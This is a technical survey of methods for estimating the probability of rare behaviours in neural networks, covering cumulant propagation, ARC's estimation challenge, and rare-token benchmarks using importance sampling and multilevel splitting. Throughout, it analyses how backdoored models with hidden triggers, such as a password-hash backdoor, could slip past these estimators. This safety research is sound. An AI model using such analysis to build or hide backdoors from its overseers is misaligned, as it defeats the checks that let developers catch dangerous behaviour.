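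In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, K = 4 did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, a higher maximum order could make the estimate worse. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the current code still beats sampling with two hidden layers but is generally less competitive.

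Wu and colleagues note that a propagated estimate, unlike a sampled one, has bias but no variance. Running the algorithm again gives the same number, so repetition neither reduces the error nor shows how large it is.

### The cost of omitting one number

The 1/nᴷ result depends on two adjustments to the basic method, and without them the error does not shrink with width at all. The first adjustment concerns the Hermite expansion. For two Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

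0.25c + 0.0796c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

At width 256, a typical covariance c between different neurons is about 0.06, and the first term alone is within 2% of the total. In wider networks, c is smaller and the approximation improves. The variance of a single neuron's output is the same series at c = 1, which sums to 0.341. Keeping only the first term gives 0.25, which is 27% too low at any width.

Wu and colleagues avoid this error with power cumulants, which are joint cumulants of powers of different neurons, such as κ(X_i², X_j). They calculate these by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. At K = 2, the algorithm therefore computes the variance of each output exactly for a Gaussian input and uses the one-term approximation only for pairs of different neurons.

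The other adjustment, used when K is odd, adds the full trace of the next order's tensor. At K = 1 this trace is the sum of all the variances, a single number per layer. Without it, the algorithm uses a variance of 1 for every neuron's input. The true variance in the first layer is about 2, so the average ReLU output is about 0.564, but the algorithm calculates 0.399. Widening the network does not reduce this error either.

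When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the mean squared error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. So an estimator can track hundreds of means and still be wrong by a fixed proportion because it leaves out one number. Wu and colleagues found the adjustments by working out which omitted terms stay large as a random network grows. An engineer would need a comparable analysis of trained networks to find the number that a rare mode would change, and that analysis does not yet exist.

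### The rare-event test

For their test on small probabilities, Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last nonlinearity with a threshold of 3. They ran 205 random seeds and sorted the cases into seven groups by true probability, each covering a factor of ten. They compared cumulant propagation with K = 3 against four baselines and gave the sampling methods about the same amount of computation, enough for N = 5,695 samples.

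| Method | How it estimates the probability | Rank below 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | calculates cumulants up to order 3 from the weights | 1 |
| Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | samples the mean, variance and third cumulant of the last input, then uses a Hermite expansion | 2 |
| Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | samples the mean and variance, then assumes a Gaussian | 3 |
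| Zero | always answers 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary sampling | counts how often the output is 1 | 5 |

The two best methods use the same three cumulants, so the difference between them comes from how accurately they estimate those cumulants. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% at a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. For a Gaussian input, that probability would put the threshold about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. A third cumulant of 0.03 would then raise the estimate by about half. With 5,695 samples, the standard error of the third cumulant is also about 0.03, so sampling noise alone can change the estimate by about half.

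The error measure partly explains why no method clearly did better than an estimate of zero at the smallest probabilities. An estimate a million times too small has almost exactly the same relative error as zero, whereas an estimate ten times too high has an error of 900%. A developer worried about catastrophes might well prefer the overestimate, even though it has the largest squared error of the three.

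More importantly, the ranking applies only to the smooth tails of random networks, since none of these networks contained a planted mode.

### Random layers and trained layers

The theory also explains why truncation works well in random networks. The input to a neuron is a sum over the whole previous layer, which is nearly Gaussian when the weights are unstructured. Wu and colleagues prove that the k-th cumulant of a single neuron's input, for even k, has a mean square of at most order n²⁻ᵏ. At width n = 256, the bound on its typical size therefore falls by a factor of 16 with each order. In a neuron that detects a rare mode, the shift instead grows by a factor of Δ with each order.

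Suppose a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ displaces a layer's activations by ten standard deviations along one direction, and the bulk has variance 1 in every direction. The mode then displaces a neuron with random weights in the next layer by about 10/16, or 0.6, standard deviations, and a neuron whose weights point along that direction by all ten. This table compares the resulting shifts with the size of the cumulants in a random network, ignoring constant factors.

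| Order | Size in a random network | Shift in a neuron with random weights | Shift in an aligned neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 |

A random layer spreads the mode so thinly across its neurons that discarding the mode's high cumulants does little harm. Training, however, can produce a neuron aligned with the mode, and a backdoored network probably needs something like one to act on its trigger. An estimator that stops at the fourth order discards the cumulants in which the mode would stand out most at that neuron.

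Wu and colleagues provide a little evidence about partly trained networks. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the loss at each of 256 steps. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks. The experiment did not include a rare event.

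### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says that even for random networks, its methods "break down as the depth grows", and it invites others to improve them. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate their average outputs using a fixed amount of computation. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling.

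The warm-up used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the depth had increased to 32 and that prizes totaled over $150,000. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced a change to networks of width 1,024 and depth 16, with entries due by October 17, 2026.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of one output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n is 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second, so at K = 2 the conjectured bound is 64 times higher for the first phase, even though its networks are much smaller.

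*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry to the second phase, combines the two approaches in a weighted average of three parts covariance propagation to one part sampling. It reports a score of 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 public networks (lower is better), about 25% below its baseline, using 9.3% of the permitted computation. If two estimates have uncorrelated errors and one has three times the mean squared error of the other, these weights are optimal and give a mean squared error 25% below that of the better estimate. However, averaging cannot recover a mode that both the sample and the propagated cumulants miss.

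Published entries may not represent the field. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, and that nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. But even the winning algorithm may reveal little about rare modes, because the contest tests how well algorithms estimate the average outputs of networks with random weights, and an algorithm could do this very well while missing every backdoor.

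### Advice about which statistics to track

For trained networks, ARC suggests in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* giving the estimator "advice", extra information about which higher-order deviations matter. A second algorithm would update the advice after each training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and updating the advice is the inductive step.

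Advice could greatly change the estimate in the example with twenty features and one trigger. A layer of width 256 has about 3 × 10²⁹ joint cumulants that involve twenty different neurons, so an estimator cannot track them all, but it could easily track one. If the advice were that a particular set of twenty features shares a cause with probability 10⁻⁶, the estimate would rise from about 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁶.

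The Alignment Research Center has worked out part of this plan for networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. The final output, before its activation function, is approximately a polynomial in the inputs. The advice is a set of tables of the polynomial's coefficients in the Hermite basis. Each cumulant of the output is then an infinite sum of products of these tables, so the method does not depend on the low orders being the largest. In 2025, the center believed it could learn the tables alongside training, but it was still looking for an efficient way to approximate the sums.

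In a related approach, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a component that training selected to reduce the loss and a remainder that the estimator can treat as random. Suppose one neuron's weights point along the trigger's direction and the other weights look random. An estimator could then keep the full distribution of that neuron's input, including its small second peak, and use ordinary cumulants for everything else. This would take little extra memory, but it requires a way to identify the neuron.

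ARC proposes that the advice could specify a more structured distribution from which the actual weights look like a typical draw. Winer relates this to sophistication, the length of the shortest description that captures an object's structure but leaves out its random details. A random string has almost no sophistication, even though it is incompressible.

ARC does not think this idea works exactly as stated. A model might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse) to its own weights. The useful structure could then lie in the function's output, and a compact description of the weights would not capture it.

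Winer gives another reason to build the advice during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a model's weights, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless, but an observer who had watched the structure form would not face the same obstacle.

The estimator also has to rely on its advice being accurate. The Alignment Research Center does not require the advice to be verifiable, reasoning that the algorithm producing it would come with a guarantee of accuracy. That guarantee is an average over the randomness of training, so in an unusual training run the advice could omit a rare mode and the estimator could return a reassuring number.

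### Matching sampling is not enough

The center's formal goal is the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every kind of network has an estimator that, given suitable advice no longer than roughly the network's description, does at least as well as sampling with the same computation. If that computation is enough for N samples, the estimator's squared error must be at most the variance of one output divided by N. The estimator must also handle many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that the advice can't simply contain the answer.

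This standard is weak for rare events. A detector output that equals 1 with probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², so it meets the standard whenever p is at most about 1/N. For a mode of weight 10⁻⁶, the principle does not require a better estimate than zero until the budget reaches about a million samples, when ordinary sampling would also begin to find the mode.

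The center acknowledges that matching sampling would not be enough and says this is its goal only for the general case. It expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit. Its example of a detector with three independent conditions shows how large the gain can be. The approach's usefulness for rare modes depends on this expectation, which the principle would not guarantee.

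### Modeling one layer at a time

Even with good advice, an estimator may lose information by describing each layer separately. In the Alignment Research Center's example of a network that computes h(x) twice and compares the results, the estimator treats the two values as independent. The same mistake can make an estimator miss a backdoor. Suppose an early layer checks for a trigger of probability 10⁻⁶, a later layer repeats the check, and the model misbehaves only if both checks succeed. An estimator that treats the checks as independent puts the probability of misbehavior at 10⁻¹², a million times too low. If the model misbehaves only when exactly one check succeeds, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

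More accurate approximations within each layer would not necessarily fix this, because the errors in different layers are correlated. The center hopes an estimator could detect that two layers perform similar computations and treat h(x) as a single coin flip. It concludes that the estimator has to model the activations of all layers together.

Choosing the approximation is another problem. The center's proposed methods minimize the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes from the true distribution P, where Q is the approximation. This average gives little weight to features that matter only on rare inputs, such as the "lethality" feature or the trigger for the twenty features. Leaving out the trigger raises the divergence by only about 8 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Including a harmless feature that improves the fit by 0.01 nats on 5% of inputs lowers it by 5 × 10⁻⁴ nats, about six times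 as much, so if there is room for only one of the two, minimizing the divergence selects the harmless feature.

The divergence after tilting both distributions is one candidate for the more sensitive objective that the center is looking for. In the one-dimensional running example, weighting the mixture and its closest Gaussian by exp(2X) raises the divergence between them from about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ nats to about 50, because the mode then accounts for nearly all of the tilted mixture's probability. This approach still requires knowing roughly which direction to tilt in.

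Modeling all the layers together creates a new difficulty, because some combinations of activations are inconsistent, meaning that no input could produce them. An estimator that gives these combinations positive probability can be badly wrong about a network that checks its own activations for consistency, since it predicts that some checks will fail when they always pass. If the estimator allows only consistent combinations, it must return zero unless it has included a catastrophic input, as with the function that has at most one bad input.

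As a possible solution, the center suggests using inconsistent sets of moments, and it mentions the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example. This algorithm assigns values to the averages of low-degree polynomials and requires, among other things, that the average of a squared polynomial never be negative. The values need not come from a real distribution. This lets an estimator allow for possibilities that it cannot rule out, but the center has not shown how to choose values for a trained network that give a good estimate of a rare event.

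Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial case of turning a network's structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director separates the plan into two bets. The director considers the first, that all computational behavior has a good explanation, very likely, but gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior itself. The director puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10%, and sees a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

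## Checking estimates against known probabilities of rare tokens

Wu and Hilton's 2024 benchmark tests estimators on trained language models, using events whose probabilities are known. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counting how often each event occurred. They then limited each estimator to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs and compared its estimates with the measured probabilities.

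The three models are small transformers with one, two and four layers, activations of width 512 and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They always output the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. The event is that the model outputs a particular target token. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses eight input distributions, all of which choose the token at each position independently. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another random English words, and a third random Python tokens ending in a colon. For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Within the budget, ordinary sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁷ even once.

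### Fitting a Gaussian to the logits

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, uses only a mean and a variance. For each sampled input, it subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit. The difference is zero if the target token wins and negative otherwise. The method fits a Gaussian to these differences and calculates the probability that the Gaussian reaches zero. (Wu and Hilton used a close approximation to this probability.)

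ARC reports that this method was barely better than giving the same well-chosen answer for every token. The shape of the tail affects the estimates much more than sampling noise, which is too small to be the main reason for this result. With 65,536 samples, the standard error of the standard deviation is about 0.3%, which changes an estimate of 10⁻⁷ by only about 8%. Under a Gaussian, the benchmark's probabilities correspond to distances of 4.3 to 6.0 standard deviations from the mean, so a tail 10% wider than the Gaussian's raises a probability of 10⁻⁷ about elevenfold. Hilton recalls that the Gaussian fitted the body of the logit distribution but not its tails.

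An accurate mean and variance can therefore give a poor estimate in a trained language model, as they did in the running example. The cause may differ, though, because an ordinary heavy tail can produce the same error as a separate mode.

### Recombining parts of the activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the sampled activations themselves instead of a fitted curve.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record each activation vector just before the model converts it to logits.
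2. Whiten the activations, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest activation to produce that token.
4. Split each sampled activation into a part a along that vector and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of the n² combinations that produce the target token.

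With n = 65,536 there are 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest nonzero estimate is 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below every probability in the benchmark. The method sorts the a parts first to avoid checking the combinations one at a time, so its running time grows only slightly faster than n.

The method works best if a and b contribute about equally to the event. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when a and b both take unusual values, each with probability 10⁻⁴. The sample will contain six or seven examples of each, and recombining them gives an estimate near 10⁻⁸ even though the two never occurred together. But if a alone must take a value that has probability 10⁻⁸, the sample will almost certainly lack it, and recombination cannot create it.

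A rare mode displaced along one direction is an example of this second kind. A sample of this size will probably contain no output from a mode of weight 10⁻⁶. If it contains none and the decomposition uses the direction of displacement, none of the 4.3 billion combinations will lie near the mode.

### Uncorrelated parts need not be independent

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but QLD treats them as independent. The two properties are equivalent for jointly Gaussian variables. Otherwise, uncorrelated variables can still have nonzero higher-order joint cumulants.

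The resulting estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose two variables A and B both have size 10 on the same 1% of inputs and size 1 on the rest, with independent random signs. They are uncorrelated, and both equal +10 with probability 0.0025. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.000025, which is a hundred times too low. Now suppose that exactly one of them is nonzero on each input, that each is nonzero half the time, and that the nonzero one is equally likely to be +1 or −1. They are again uncorrelated. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives a 1/16 chance that both equal +1, but the true probability is zero.

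The error can be enormous when there are many constraints. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the 27 constraints on rows, columns and boxes as independent. This gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ grids, while the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Starting from grids whose boxes are valid raises the estimate to about 15,000.

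As with the twenty features, pairwise statistics would not fix this. If we drop the box constraints and keep only the 18 constraints on rows and columns, any two are exactly independent, because a row and a column share just one cell, but an estimate that treats all 18 as independent is still too low by a factor of about 90,000.

### Searching for inputs that produce the token

Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the target token, then corrects for having looked. Let D(x) be the original probability of input x, and let C(x) be 1 if x produces the target token and 0 otherwise. For any other distribution Q,

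P = Σ D(x) C(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · C(x)

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), which is valid as long as Q(x) is positive for every input that contributes to P. This sum is the average of C(x)·D(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from Q. We can therefore get an unbiased estimate of P by sampling from Q, giving each successful input the weight D(x)/Q(x) and each unsuccessful one zero, and averaging over all samples.

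Suppose the model outputs the target token when three particular tokens appear in three positions, each with probability 1/100. Then P = 10⁻⁶. If Q raises each of these probabilities to 1/2, one input in eight produces the target token, and each of those inputs has weight (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples from Q estimate P to within about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 140 million samples for the same accuracy.

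The estimate can still be badly wrong if Q misses another way of producing the token. Suppose a second set of three tokens in the same positions also produces it and has the same original probability, so the true P is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If Q raises the probabilities of the first set and lowers those of all other tokens, the second set appears only about once in 8 million samples. Nearly every run of a thousand samples then returns about half the true probability. The method remains unbiased because the rare run that finds the second set returns an estimate almost 4,000 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "under-coverage".

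Wu and Hilton tested two ways of choosing Q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. It multiplies a token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is a gradient-based estimate of how much the token raises the target logit, and T is a temperature. A lower temperature favors tokens with high s more strongly. ITGIS can miss interactions between tokens, such as when the target token has the highest logit only if the last two input tokens match.

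Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input. Its distribution is

Q(x) = D(x) exp(M(x)/T) / Z

where M(x) is the target token's logit. The constant Z is the tilted average of that logit with λ = 1/T, so the method samples from a tilted distribution. We don't need to know Z in advance, because the average of exp(−M(x)/T) under Q is exactly 1/Z. The algorithm reaches Q through a random walk that changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose replacements, an idea taken from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, and accepts or rejects each one so that the walk visits inputs in proportion to Q(x).

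Wu and Hilton found that both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, and that QLD beat the Gaussian fit. ITGIS did better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions of their input tokens.

### Scoring very small probabilities

That ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. They used the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

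r − ln r − 1

An exact estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the loss is 992 for an underestimate and 5.9 for an overestimate.

The loss is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting the mean of its distribution over the true probability. If that mean is m, the expected loss from reporting e is m/e + ln e plus a constant, which is smallest at e = m. Squared error in the logarithm does not have this property. An estimator that gives equal weight to 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ would minimize that loss by reporting 10⁻⁷, although the mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

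An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss, and the search methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's estimates with a curve of the form axᶜ + b before scoring them. They fitted the constants to the known probabilities, leaving out the token being scored. The transformation turns an estimate of zero into b and ordinary sampling into a constant guess. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the best constant guess would score about 2.4.

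The published ranking therefore compares how well each method's estimates predict the true probabilities after calibration. A developer estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would not have the true probabilities needed for calibration and would have to use the raw estimates.

Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which can score the raw estimates. For a true probability P and an estimate e, it integrates (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) from t = P to t = e and multiplies the result by P^(α−2) to make losses comparable across probabilities. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor m give about the same loss. With ε = 0, both losses are exactly 2√m + 2/√m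 − 4, which is 3.0 for a factor of 10, 16 for a factor of 100 and 59 for a factor of 1,000.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also add an estimator to the benchmark. It uses multilevel splitting, which expresses a very small probability as a product of larger ones. If a score must pass thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K for the event to occur, then

P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1))

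Earlier researchers used the method to search for inputs that fool image classifiers. Parulekar and Liu apply it to activations, which vary continuously and are easier to adjust gradually than text. They call their version Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS).

1. Whiten 65,536 sampled activations and choose a distribution to represent them, called the prior.
2. Take 2,000 of the activations and score each by how far the target token's logit exceeds the highest other logit. The score is negative when the target token loses.
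3. Set a threshold that about 40% of the scores pass. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each activation through 900 small random steps that favor likely values under the prior. Reject any step that takes the score below the threshold.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived at each level.

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. If the random steps mixed the activations perfectly, the relative standard error would be about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need around 60 billion runs to match that. However, this is only the error in estimating the event's probability under the prior, so more particles and steps won't correct the estimate if the prior's tails are wrong.

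Parulekar and Liu tested this on the two-layer model with twelve target tokens from each of three input distributions. They compared a Gaussian prior with Student-t priors, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian when their degrees of freedom are low, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. On hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were that low with a Gaussian prior, 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and none with three. The choice of prior made little difference for the other two distributions, English words and Python tokens.

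The Gaussian result is direct evidence against relying on low-order cumulants, because a Gaussian prior in whitened coordinates uses only the sampled means and covariances and sets all higher cumulants to zero. For eleven of the twelve hexadecimal tokens, the resulting estimates were off by more than a factor of 1,000. The test was small, with one run per token, and the other distributions show that the Gaussian assumption is sometimes adequate.

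The standard version uses five degrees of freedom. It treats the whitened coordinates as independent, so it still partly has the problem with QLD. Parulekar and Liu also tried a prior in which the coordinates share a common random scale, like A and B in the first example above, so that large values tend to occur together. This prior corrected the estimate for the one hexadecimal token whose probability the standard prior had underestimated by a factor of 1,000 or more.

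A heavy-tailed prior can reduce underestimation without revealing whether a rare mode exists. In the running example, a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and variance 1 exceeds the catastrophe threshold of 7 with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is 140 times too high if the mode is present and about 100 million times too high if it is absent. The estimate is nearly the same in both cases because it comes from the assumed tail. Activation-space methods may also count activations that no input can produce.

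### How the penalty changes the ranking

This table gives Parulekar and Liu's average losses over the eight input distributions. The first three rows use α = 1.5, which treats errors in both directions about equally. The others use α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more heavily.

| Penalty | Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About equal | 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
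| About equal | 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| About equal | 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Heavier for underestimates | 1 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| Heavier for underestimates | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Heavier for underestimates | 4 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Under the equal penalty, a method would have a loss of 17 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, and a loss of 67 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 1,300. A few very bad estimates can dominate these averages, so typical errors may be smaller, but even the best method is far from precise. The near tie on the two-layer model comes from the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, the average loss would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

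The search methods rank last here, although they ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two comparisons treat estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton's calibration replaces each zero with a plausible probability, whereas Parulekar and Liu penalize the zero itself. The size of that penalty is partly arbitrary. With their choice of ε and α = 1.5, an estimate of zero receives a penalty of about 30 for a token of probability 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 for a token of probability 10⁻⁵. The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS depends much less on ε. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the original QLD code that had made its estimates worse.

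QLD does better under the heavier penalty because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. At α = 2, the penalty is about 6 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and about 67,000 for one 67,000 times too low. If one in every hundred GA-AMLS estimates were that low, those estimates alone would produce its average penalty of 670 on the one-layer model.

Estimates need to distinguish probable events from improbable ones, and this matters more than whether they are too high or too low. An overestimate is usually the safer mistake for a catastrophic behavior, but an estimator that always gave a high number would be useless for deciding which models to deploy. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, a developer could measure that factor on more common events and divide it out. Errors that vary from one event to the next are harder to correct. Within each combination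 of model and input distribution, the standard deviation of the error across tokens was between 0.6 and 1.8 orders of magnitude for QLD and between 0.7 and 3.1 for GA-AMLS. Repeated runs on the same token varied far less. The lower range across tokens favors QLD, although its bias grows as tokens become rarer, so a correction measured on common tokens would not fully remove that bias.

Under the equal penalty, GA-AMLS beats QLD by a wide margin on all three models for the rarest tokens, those with probabilities of roughly 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. Above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD wins on the two-layer and four-layer models. The true probabilities are uncertain at the low end because a token of probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear only about four times in 2³² inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer won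 on every model under the equal penalty, but it still won when they gave rarer tokens more weight.

GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD and three to seven times as long as the search methods, so the table compares methods that use different amounts of computation.

### When searching cannot work

ARC gives an example in which every search method fails but a simple estimate succeeds. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, and gradients don't help, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the bits as independent coin flips gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for any particular output. This is a good estimate when the inputs are varied and have no special relation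 to that output.

ARC remained interested in estimates based on activations, even though importance sampling did better on its benchmark, because importance sampling has to search for bad inputs. If a model's trigger is as hard to find as the input to a hash function, a search will not find it, however much the search improves. During training, lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is a form of adversarial training. An estimate that needs no bad inputs could be used to train against triggers that nobody can find.

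The independence estimate fails if the inputs have a special relation to the output. Suppose an attacker chooses a secret password and builds a model that misbehaves when the hash of its input matches the stored hash of that password. If the password appears in one prompt per million, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, but the independence estimate is about 10⁻⁷⁷ and a search would still return zero. As with the logical formula whose author planted a solution, a good estimate would need some of the attacker's knowledge.

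### Rare tokens and rare modes

A rare token does not necessarily indicate a rare mode. Wu and Hilton picked tokens that their models seldom output, but did not train the models to have hidden behaviors. Some of these tokens may have the highest logit only on a separate group of unusual inputs, while others may have it in the ordinary tail of the logit distribution. The benchmark does not distinguish the two cases, so a method that extrapolates smooth tails accurately could score well on it and still miss a backdoor.

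Independent input tokens also make the problem simpler than it would be with real prompts. A trigger phrase can still occur by chance, but its words are not correlated as they are in ordinary text. ITGIS needs this independence by definition, whereas QLD and the Gaussian fit could run unchanged on natural prompts. If a single token were dangerous, developers could just block it. ARC is more concerned about behavior that unfolds over many tokens, such as forming and carrying out a plan. The formal setup can describe some of this behavior, for instance by defining the event as a second model ending its answer with "YES" when asked whether a piece of code contains bugs.

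The benchmark also cannot measure how often an estimator would raise a false alarm about a model with no rare mode, because every target token appeared at least a few times in the 4.3 billion test runs. Anyone using an estimate to decide whether a model is safe would need to know this rate, and could find it only by testing pairs of models with and without the behavior.

Later work suggests that the search methods may not scale easily. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues sped up MHIS by using a quick gradient-based test to discard poor proposals before running the full model. This cut its running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model, with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger language model, the estimates from both the original and the faster version were far from the true probabilities and tended to be too low. Cao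 and colleagues suspect that the random walk seldom reached the inputs that produce the target token. Parulekar and Liu report results only for the original three models, so it is also unknown whether their prior would fit a larger model's activations.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead studies events that arise from random sampling of a model's output after a fixed prompt. It describes the analysis of rare events in language models as still "at an early stage".

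## Measuring rare reasoning paths and completions for a fixed prompt

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, all the randomness comes from the input. When a model samples its tokens, a tester may instead want to know how often sampling produces the rare behavior for a fixed prompt.

### Per-prompt risk and repeat offenses

Let Q(c) be the probability that the model misbehaves when it answers prompt c. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) calls this the query risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls it the elicitation probability. The overall probability of misbehavior is E[Q], the average of Q over the prompts users send.

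Suppose two models each misbehave in one output per million. In model A, Q is 10⁻⁶ for every prompt. Model B has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt per million, and Q is 1 for those prompts and 0 for all others. If we sample one output per random prompt and record 1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise, we get a Bernoulli variable with p = 10⁻⁶ for either model. Its mean, variance and higher cumulants are the same for both, so we can't distinguish the models using any statistic of single outcomes.

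The difference appears when we run each prompt twice. The two runs are independent once we know the prompt, so both misbehave with probability E[Q²]. If the first run misbehaved, the chance that the second does too is

E[Q²]/E[Q]

This repeat-offense rate is 10⁻⁶ for model A and 1 for model B. Many real cases probably lie in between. If one prompt in 10,000 has a 1% risk and the rest have none, the overall probability is again 10⁻⁶, but the repeat-offense rate is 0.01.

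A second-order statistic is therefore enough here, as long as it compares two runs of the same prompt. The covariance between the two outcomes is the variance of Q, which is 0 for model A and about 10⁻⁶ for model B. This difference is tiny in absolute terms, but the correlation is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. An estimator that works from the weights could calculate this covariance only if it modeled two copies of the network with the same prompt but separate sampling randomness.

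The distinction also affects how a tester should divide a million runs among prompts. With model A, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% however the runs are divided. With model B, it is 63% for a million different prompts but only 0.1% for a thousand prompts with a thousand runs each. Once a failure turns up, rerunning its prompt a few hundred times gives a first estimate of the repeat-offense rate. If a prompt fails in k of n runs, k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of Q², whereas (k/n)² is too high on average.

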